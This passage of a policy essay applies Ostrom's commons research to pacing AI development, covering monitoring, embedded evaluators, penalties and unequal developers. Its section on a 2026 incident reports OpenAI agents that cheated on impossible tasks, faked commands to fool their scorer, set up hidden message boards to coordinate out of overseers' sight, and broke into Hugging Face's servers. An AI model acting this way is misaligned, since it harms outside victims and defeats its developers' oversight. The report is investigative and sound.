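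The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, offers a more regular channel. In March 2025 it announced that its members, who by then included Amazon and Meta, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members benefit directly because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. This incentive to share is strongest when the threat comes from outside attackers, but a member that is secretly training faster than it promised gains nothing by reporting itself.

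A 2025 California law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state keeps the reports confidential. The law's definition of an incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and models that escape control, so a developer that broke an agreed speed limit would not have to report it.

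Employees can see things that none of these channels reveal. In June 2024 *The New York Times* published a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and later acknowledged it. The test skipped a safety step the two companies had agreed on, which is much like breaching a pact, and the public learned of it about a year and a half later. California's law now protects some safety staff who report serious dangers, but the timing of any disclosure still depends on when someone decides to speak.

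### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit known weaknesses in software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

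About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to the agents' wish to learn how OpenAI would score their work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | By OpenAI's account, agents in training are already using improvised message boards |
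| 26 June | By OpenAI's account, a model first gains administrator access to the package store |
| 8 July | An agent starts the main message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 29 July | OpenAI and METR agree on an independent investigation |
| 26 August | METR publishes its findings |

Outsiders received an independent account 46 days after the break-in and two months after a model first gained administrator access to the package store. That is quick for an accident inquiry. OpenAI had already made its own report of the break-in, and it let the investigators start while its staff were still working out what had happened.

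OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates METR could investigate and agreed to seven questions. It had asked METR to add one of them, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the agents had compromised its systems, or whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning.

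The investigators learned a great deal within those limits. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR estimated that the agents in this set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main board. But the team could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down.

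The records were not wholly reliable. At least 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked to test ways of fooling the scoring system. The fakes that METR found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Many transcripts were also too long for people to read in the time available, so METR relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in the analysis and couldn't rule out deliberate deception. Irrigators don't face these problems when they can see for themselves that a neighbour's gate is open at the wrong hour.

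On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and wanted the law to require this if necessary. METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern had influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

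METR has also called on companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major developers.

The case was in some ways an easy test of monitoring. The attack had a victim with its own servers and its own reasons to investigate, much like a fisher at Alanya who finds a stranger at his site. The earlier message boards had no obvious victim outside OpenAI, and outsiders had little chance of noticing them. Rivals could not have learned much by waiting for a release either, because about 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. A developer that secretly exceeded an agreed pace of training would also leave no victim. METR's investigation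 therefore shows how much outsiders can find out once a company lets them in, but it provides little evidence about whether they would know when to ask.

### Evaluators who stay

Evaluators who are already inside a company can examine its work without waiting for an incident. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's (Amodei 2026). These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to the arrangement whatever its rivals did.

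Later that month six companies accepted voluntary audits and board oversight in the White House accord, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members had desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture.

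Anthropic chose these evaluators itself. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists expertise and independence among the company's criteria, so an evaluator should neither hold shares in Anthropic nor depend on it financially. METR fits these criteria fairly well. Its standard policy is to take no payment from a developer for an independent assessment, though it accepts free use of the developer's models, which it valued at about $400,000 for the Hugging Face investigation. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need the companies' fees.

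An embedded evaluator depends on the company it inspects for access. Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily and can presumably withdraw it, and it can require METR to redact sensitive findings. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's other rivals have the most reason to worry about cheating at Anthropic, but they have no say in who monitors it and can't replace an evaluator who misses something. Ostrom's guards were in nearly the opposite position, because they answered to all the users, including those who would suffer if a neighbour broke the rules. In Cox and colleagues' review, having monitors of that kind distinguished successes from failures better than any other condition.

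METR's work with several developers reduces the problem a little, because METR would lose its value to all of them if it became known for going easy on one. Developers could also appoint an evaluator jointly. Ostrom suggested that herders might hire a private agent to enforce their agreement, and noted that professional sports leagues employ monitors to enforce the rules among competing clubs. If AI developers did the same, each would share the cost and vote on appointing and dismissing the evaluator. They would also have to agree that no developer could shut the evaluator out on its own.

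Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a different remedy, a new law with embedded evaluators as one of its five principles. A legal requirement could stop a company from ending the evaluators' access when it became inconvenient. The evaluators would then answer partly to the state, like bank supervisors. Ostrom was wary of that arrangement because an agency that hires monitors must ensure that they do their job, whereas people who made an agreement for their own benefit have reason to watch each other.

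### Checking a promise without giving away the method

A developer in a pact needs to know whether its rivals are keeping their promises, but it doesn't need to know how they build their models. Information about compliance reassures members, while information about capability can make them race harder, as it often did in Armstrong and colleagues' model. An evaluator who saw everything but reported only on compliance could, in principle, reassure rivals without revealing each other's secrets.

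Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out anything that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which of them depended on redacted material. Competitors can see those conclusions, but they have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence.

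With pacing, however, the two kinds of information overlap. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Any check on a speed limit would require an estimate like this, and a competitor that read it would also learn how quickly it was falling behind. An evaluator could reveal less by publishing only whether a company had stayed within the limit, but if the company had exceeded it, a rival would still know that it needed to catch up.

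Even with full access, an evaluator may not be able to give a clear answer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later, whereas the last half of the progress in Gan's illustrative race took only about three months.

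One of Ostrom's games shows how much such uncertainty matters. Take the two herders who each earn 10 by keeping to the limit, while either could earn 11 by overgrazing alone. A regulator fines anyone it believes has overgrazed, and it judges each herder correctly with probability a. If the fine is F, an honest herder expects to lose (1 − a)F to mistaken fines, and a cheat expects to lose aF. Keeping to the limit pays if

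10 − (1 − a)F > 11 − aF,

which simplifies to a > 1/2 + 1/(2F). The condition is the same if the other herder overgrazes. Ostrom used a fine of 2, so the regulator has to be right more than 75% of the time. At 70% both herders still overgraze, and the fines leave them worse off than if there had been no regulator.

With a fine of 10, the regulator needs to be right only 55% of the time. The light first penalties that Ostrom found in lasting commons therefore suit offences that are easy to see, like a boat at the wrong fishing site. Developers could make offences easier to see by making simpler promises. An evaluator with access to a company's logs can check far more reliably whether the company waited an agreed number of weeks before using a new model than whether the model had crossed a threshold of danger.

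## Rules and penalties among developers since 2023

An evaluator who catches a developer breaking a promise can only report it, which changes little unless someone is willing and able to penalize the developer. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that covenants are only words unless force backs them, and that people therefore need a ruler to enforce them. Ostrom and two colleagues used a laboratory game to test whether the members of a group could enforce their agreements themselves.

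### An experiment with fines

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) put students into groups of eight. In each round, every student divided tokens between a private market, which paid a fixed return, and a shared one, whose return per token fell as the group invested more. A group gained most from the shared market by investing 36 tokens there. If each student considered only their own earnings, the group would invest 64 and get about 39% of that gain.

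Some groups could talk. In others, students saw what each member had done, identified only by an anonymous number, and could pay a small fee to fine one of them a larger sum. These are the results for groups in which each student had 25 tokens a round.

| What the students could do | Share of the possible gain | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
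| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once, with fines that the experimenters introduced | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, with fines that the group chose to have | 93% | 90% |

Students who could fine one another but not talk ended up worse off than they would have been without fines. They had never agreed on a limit, so nobody could say what counted as an offence. The fines improved behaviour, but the students lost most of what they gained from this because they fined one another heavily, sometimes in blind revenge.

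The groups that talked and chose to have fines did best, partly because they rarely had to use them. Their members broke the agreement about 4% of the time, compared with 42% in groups that rejected fines. Only a handful of groups were given the choice, and the ones that wanted fines may have been more cooperative to begin with. Still, no outside authority made or enforced their agreements, which is hard to reconcile with Hobbes.

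So far, AI developers have been like the groups in the experiment that could talk but could not fine one another. Every group in the experiment also had a complete record of what each member did in the last round, and AI developers have no such record of each other's actions.

### Why the first penalty is usually small

In the simple repeated game, the only penalty for defection is the end of the pact. That hurts the honest members as much as the cheat, and it is far too severe for a minor breach. Suppose instead that the pact continues, and that the defector pays a fine F when the others find out. As before, a developer earns c per period while it holds back and d while it secretly defects, the others take L periods to notice, and δ is the discount factor. The fine deters defection if

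F ≥ (d − c)(1 − δ^L) / [(1 − δ)δ^L].

If three developers share a prize equally and δ = 0.9, a fine worth 2.2 periods of a developer's ordinary earnings is enough to deter a violation that the others notice after one period. The fine has to be worth 7.4 periods of earnings if they notice after three periods, and 17.6 if they notice after six.

By this arithmetic, the pennies that the guards of Castellón collected could deter only very small or very quickly noticed offences. On Levi's account, light fines worked there because most people wanted to comply as long as others did. Many places also had heavier penalties in reserve. In the Japanese villages Ostrom described, a guard could take an offender's harvest and equipment, and the offender had to pay the village to get the equipment back. The fines ranged from very low to very high, depending on the offence and on how readily the offender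 made amends. In the worst cases the village could cut off all contact with a household or banish it, but it rarely did.

A light penalty also lets a group admit that a rule was wrong without abandoning it. One year in the village of Hirano, the headman set the official opening day of the commons too late for villagers to cut the poles they needed to save their vegetable crop. Many people entered early, and their penalty was a donation to the village school instead of the usual sake.

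In their review, Cox and colleagues found positive evidence for graduated sanctions, but it was weaker than the evidence for monitoring. Such sanctions would be especially useful in an AI pact because breaches could range from publishing a safety report three weeks late to hiding a training run. If expulsion were the only penalty, members would probably never impose it for a late report, and after a few late reports went unpunished, they might doubt that they would impose it for anything.

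### What developers have promised

In July 2023 seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect unreleased model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The Frontier Model Forum, founded the same summer as the original commitments, gave the largest developers a place to discuss safety practices but no power over one another.

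At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries made a stricter promise, and four more joined later. The signatories included Z.ai, then called Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document that lists the most dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards those abilities would require. Each would also state the point at which a risk became intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that point, it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

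This is the closest rival developers have come to jointly promising to stop. But each company set its own threshold, judged for itself whether it had crossed that threshold, and could rewrite the framework afterwards.

Two companies rewrote their safety frameworks with their rivals in mind. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the decision publicly. Anthropic's original framework, published in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would set the pace of development.

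The taxpayers Levi describes reason similarly, but a tax office can reassure them that others are paying. Anthropic could not get the same promise from its rivals, so it withdrew the commitment before the situation it was written for arose.

Later that year, AI company employees pressed for a joint slowdown. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei published his own call for pacing in September, and on 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed it. They agreed that development should be paced, but nobody could have broken such an endorsement, because it does not set a speed, a starting date or a consequence for ignoring it.

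### How well the companies kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most direct test of the 2023 promises. It grades all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed scoring guide based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

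The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. Membership may have helped, but it is at least as likely that they ranked highest because they build frontier models, and the commitments fit that business much better than Apple's.

A company can also score low because it did not disclose something it did. Security teams, for example, have good reason not to describe their defences. The researchers found much of the commitments' wording so vague that it was hard to tell what would satisfy it. More than two years after the first companies signed, it was still highly uncertain from the public record what they had done. The researchers put much of the blame on the White House, which had created no mechanism to monitor the commitments or to tell the public about them.

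The Seoul promise was easier to check, since a company either publishes a framework or does not. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks at the end of 2025, out of 20 signatories. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the quality of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have reached only 52%, so even the highest scorers could have improved a lot by adopting each other's practices.

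The signatories of the Seoul commitments had no agreed response when one of them fell short. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework and said it would finish it within three months, but took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published detailed safety results only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The criticism came from politicians and campaigners. The other signatories were better placed to judge whether Google was right, but had no procedure for doing so.

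California has since attached a penalty to such promises. Its 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. One fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. That is proportionally close to a Castellón fine, and it could work the same way, as an official reminder noticed by other companies and customers. But a company can still lawfully loosen its framework if it publishes and explains the change.

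### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is the developers' most recent joint agreement. As Mascellino reported, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from breaking into other systems.
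2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The design addresses a real weakness. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal security warnings months before the company's models broke into outside systems. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Under the accord, such warnings should reach directors who do not run the product.

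Each of the accord's four layers operates inside a single company, although Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). None of the layers gives OpenAI, for example, any say in how Anthropic runs its controls, or any right to learn that they have failed. The only joint element is a promise to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. The accord also sets no limit on speed, so a company could satisfy every layer while training its next model as fast as its chips allow.

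The accord carries no penalty either. Duball reported that the White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". When asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch bad actors, but this applies more to criminals who use AI than to developers who cut corners. The accord leaves room for later laws. Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei stressed the accord was only "a start", whereas the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

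Outside opinion divided along similar lines. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard of self-regulation, but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quoted, thought only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the danger.

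The signatories' conduct in the ten weeks since then has been mixed. Anthropic brought in METR's embedded evaluators in October, which goes beyond the third layer, but Amodei had promised this before the accord existed. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, as Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The accord does not mention pace, so the release broke no promise. It does suggest that the endorsements of 12 September constrained developers very little, although a company can also release more often by dividing the same progress into smaller steps.

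### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research. Smaller-scale research continues.

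The training delay is restraint in the full sense, because it disadvantages Anthropic if nobody follows. The AI Futures Project modelled its effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

The estimate is a model's forecast, and nobody can check it directly. Its direction is plausible, because other companies keep training and Anthropic's own researchers can keep improving their methods while the large run waits. By this estimate, a six-week delay at one company would give everyone else about a twentieth of that time.

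The 14-day delay may matter more as a first step. One company has to hold back before others can respond in kind, and a company that has already done so can more credibly ask for a joint rule. An embedded evaluator can also easily check whether the company waited. Five days after the announcement, it was too early to tell whether any rival would copy the delay.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

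Other industries have had to decide what to do about a careless member. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Joseph Rees told its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title describes the operators' motive, since another serious accident at any plant could have led the public to demand that all of them close.

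Every couple of years, INPO sends a team to each plant that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team watches the work for about two weeks and grades the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but its president reads them out to the assembled chief executives, so the executive whose plant received the lowest mark has to hear it among the people whose business he is endangering. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets what a utility pays for insurance.

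Shame and insurance premiums were not always enough to make a plant improve. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's authority depended on the regulator in the background.

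American nuclear plants ran much more reliably by the 1990s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident. The utilities also had an advantage that AI developers lack, because most were regional monopolies and could teach a neighbour how to run a plant safely without losing customers.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

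A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. The American chemical industry, which feared for its reputation, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988. Companies had to accept it to belong to the main trade association. Members pledged to follow codes on pollution, plant safety, transport and relations with neighbours, and reported their own progress. The association could expel a company for failing to comply, but did not.

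King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996. They used government records of toxic emissions from more than 3,000 facilities, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and adjusted for size and type of business. Members improved no faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than was usual for their industry were also more likely to be members.

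A later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion, estimating that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. One explanation is that the label protected members from criticism and reduced the pressure on them to improve.

Penalties can change who joins as well as how members behave. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade associations' programmes and found that the chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, attracted dirtier firms, while a forestry programme whose association did expel firms attracted cleaner ones. The chemical association later required outside auditors to certify its members' management systems.

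| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a member | INPO's staff and people from other operators | The member itself | The member's own staff and an outside evaluator |
| Who hears the result | The other chief executives and the insurer | The association | The member's own board |
| Cost of a bad result | Peer pressure, higher premiums | None in practice | None announced |
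| Government behind it | A regulator that can close a plant | A regulator with separate pollution rules | No federal regulator for frontier AI |
| Competition among members | Little | Considerable | Intense |

The AI record on penalties resembles that of early Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program. The accord improves on the early program by requiring an outside evaluator, which is roughly the step the chemical industry took later. Responsible Care's members also joined for the sake of a shared reputation, as the six companies did when they signed at the White House during a run of embarrassing incidents.

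The resemblance to INPO is mostly in motive. Three Mile Island made one company's failure a problem for every utility, and the break-in at Hugging Face did a little of the same for AI developers. But after Three Mile Island the utilities had a strict regulator, whereas the White House prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised this preference. If Rees is right about Peach Bottom, developers that copied INPO's inspections without a regulator behind them would struggle to correct the members that most needed it.

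### Penalties within the developers' reach

Developers could still do more to penalize one another. The following steps apply Ostrom's principle and INPO's practice, and the companies have not discussed them as a scheme.

The mildest penalty would use what the accord already provides. At each regular meeting, an evaluator could tell the chief executives which promises each company had kept, and send the same findings to the board committees. The companies would have to share results they now keep internal. If a company did not correct a fault by an agreed date, the evaluator could publish the fault. Publication would probably hurt more than it did in 2023, at least for a company that hopes to sell shares to the public. Duball reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus already warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

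Members could also stop giving an offender the warnings about attacks that they share through the Frontier Model Forum. Some could cut off an offender's hardware, since Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry and Google rents computing power to Anthropic. These penalties resemble the Japanese villages' ostracism and have similar drawbacks. A company without security warnings becomes easier to attack, which could endanger everyone. Cutting off a rival's computing power would look like an attack on a competitor and might be illegal, and the supplier would lose a large customer.

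That last difficulty affects every penalty that one developer would impose on another. An accuser gains customers when its rival suffers, so the rival can dismiss even a sound accusation as self-interested. The students who fined each other had no such motive. The companies could jointly appoint an evaluator to decide whether an offence had taken place. They would then only have to apply a penalty they had agreed on earlier.

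The developers could lighten that duty by each placing a deposit with a neutral party. A developer would lose part of its deposit for a small breach and all of it for a grave or repeated one, so nobody would have to collect a fine from an unwilling offender or give up a customer to punish one. With three equal developers, a deposit worth 2.2 months of earnings would be enough to deter defection if evaluators found every defection within a month. If detection took six months, the deposit would have to be worth nearly a year and a half of earnings. Even the larger deposit assumes that the offender returns to an equal share afterwards, and a developer that expected to win the race outright could accept losing it.

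## Unequal stakes among developers and harm to people outside the group

Ostrom expected users to adopt a rule more readily if it would affect most of them in similar ways. A deposit worth six months of earnings would affect a company with large profits differently from one that loses billions every quarter. Frontier developers differ widely in income, in prospects and in how much they fear a disaster, so they may fail to agree. They may also agree too easily, on rules that suit all of them but do little for the billions of people outside the group.

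### Pasadena and the Raymond Basin

Inequality can help a group organize. A member that uses most of a resource gains the most from protecting it, and often has the means to start work that smaller members would leave to others.

The Raymond Basin, an underground reservoir beneath Pasadena and several neighbouring cities in California, had such a member. From 1913 onward its users pumped out more water than flowed back in, and Pasadena pumped as much as all the others combined. Between 1914 and 1923 the city caught floodwater and spread it over gravel at the foot of the mountains. The water seeped into the basin, where anyone could pump it. By the 1930s Pasadena was no longer willing to pay for benefits that others got for free. It proposed that everyone cut back together, and when that failed it sued the city of Alhambra and 30 other producers in 1937.

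The court had a state agency study the basin. The study took until 1943 and cost about $53,000. It found that the parties were pumping 29,400 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep), when the basin could safely supply 21,900. The parties now had a single set of facts, and the judge might decide for them who had to stop pumping.

In Ostrom's simplified version of their bargaining problem, the owners of land above the basin pump 12,000 acre-feet, cities and water companies pump 18,000, and the total has to fall to 22,000. The law was so unclear that either side might win outright. The winner would keep its full amount and the loser would have to give up 8,000, which would leave the cities and companies with 10,000 or the landowners with 4,000. Equal percentage cuts would leave the landowners about 8,800 and the others about 13,200, so neither side would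 lose more than 4,800.

Within six months the parties drafted an agreement to reduce their pumping proportionally, and all but two of the 32 signed. One of the two signed later, and the judge's order of December 1944 also bound the one that never did. A state watermaster monitored the pumping, and the parties paid two-thirds of the cost. Producers hit hardest by the reduction could rent water from the others through an exchange pool.

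Pasadena's size explains why it acted first, but the idea failed as a voluntary proposal and succeeded once a court could impose something worse. No AI developer is as dominant as Pasadena was, and none can turn to a court that could order its rivals to slow down. Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 is more like the floodwater project, since it gives everyone a small benefit and obliges nobody to follow.

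### When inequality prevents agreement

In the West Basin, a larger reservoir beside the ocean, no producer dominated, and salt water threatened coastal wells long before inland ones. The parties had to choose a base year for dividing the water. Rights based on pumping in 1944 totaled about 44,000 acre-feet, and those based on 1949 about 64,000. The later year was easier to accept because it allowed a smaller cut, but it rewarded producers that had expanded between the two years.

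The California Water Service Company had helped start the lawsuit and had not increased its pumping since 1944. The choice of 1949 reduced its share relative to the others, and it refused to sign, but it still kept to its limit. The inland city of Hawthorne, which thought its own water was safe, also refused. It pumped more each year and saved at least $100,000, at considerable cost to its neighbours.

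To avoid cutting back alone, the other producers had made their agreement take effect only after producers holding at least 80% of the rights had signed. AI developers could write a pact the same way, but a holdout would be more dangerous to them because it might take the lead in AI, whereas Hawthorne could gain only some extra water.

A limit based on past use would also reopen the argument about the base year. If each developer's training limit depended on the computing power it used in 2026, the limit would favour whoever had bought chips fastest. Discussing such a rule in advance could make developers rush to buy more chips.

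Large users sometimes have no interest in a limit. Hamilton describes California's San Joaquin Valley, where groundwater had fallen by hundreds of feet in many places by the 1970s. The largest farms could dig deeper wells, so they had little incentive to manage the water jointly. Pasadena had no such alternative because it relied on the same basin as everyone else. A developer that expects to win the AI race resembles those large farms, at least as long as it thinks the race will ruin only its competitors.

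In their work on groundwater, Ayres, Edwards and Libecap cite research on oil fields where the number of firms and the differences among them made it harder to limit competitive drilling. At Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, some companies owned mostly oil and others mostly gas, so they disagreed about how to manage the field. Output began to decline early, in 1988, because they had not fully agreed to run it as a single unit. Pranab Bardhan's *Irrigation and Cooperation* (2000) surveyed 48 irrigation communities in southern India and found that those with more unequal landholdings generally maintained their channels worse.

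Suitable rules can make up for some inequality, as Poteete and Ostrom also concluded from their research on forests. In a Philippine federation of nine irrigation societies, the three that supplied 48% of the labour and materials received 55% of the water, and the three that supplied 22% received 20%. Sending more water downstream would have raised the total harvest, but none of the farmers surveyed complained that the division was unfair. Still, Ostrom noted that none of her long-lasting cases involved people who differed greatly in wealth, skills or knowledge. So those cases give little guidance on a group as unequal as the AI developers.

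### How the developers differ

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead in capability, but their finances differ greatly. The table gives results for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's figures come from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), those for Alphabet, Google's parent company, from *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026), and those for SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, from *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). OpenAI's revenue figure comes from *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), and its loss figure from *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

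| Company | Revenue | Operating result | Main sources of income | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $127.6 billion | $40.6 billion profit | Search, other services, cloud computing | Public for many years |
| Anthropic | $17 billion | $0.6 billion loss | AI models | Public since November 2026 |
| SpaceX | $14.6 billion | $2.8 billion profit | AI and leased computing power, satellite internet | Public since June 2026 |
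| OpenAI | $10 billion | $10.9 billion loss | AI models | Listing postponed until 2027 |

OpenAI and Anthropic calculate revenue differently, so the gap between them is uncertain, but the contrast with Alphabet is clear. At these rates, Alphabet would earn about $81 billion in six months, while OpenAI would lose about $22 billion. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and would probably owe much of that even if it didn't train a new model.

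SpaceX has an unusual mix of interests because it competes with Anthropic and Google but also leases computing power to both, so it earns money when they grow. A slowdown might help its Grok model catch up but leave it with fewer customers for its data centres.

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and was itself selling about 956 million of them, for roughly $79 billion before fees. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The proceeds could pay for a long delay. But the new stockholders bought expecting growth, and the share price will fall if they think a delay has made the company lose its lead. OpenAI still has to persuade investors to buy, so it has even more reason to avoid a quarter with nothing new to show.

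Developers also differ in whether they could follow a given rule. A company that sells access to a model can withdraw it if it proves dangerous. Moonshot and Z.ai publish their models' parameters, so they could promise to be cautious before releasing a model, but not to withdraw it afterward.

Industry leaders also differ in how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Elon Musk has put it at 10% to 20%. Demis Hassabis has declined to name a number but considers the risk too large to neglect. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which also signed the White House accord, has complained that talk of doom does harm.

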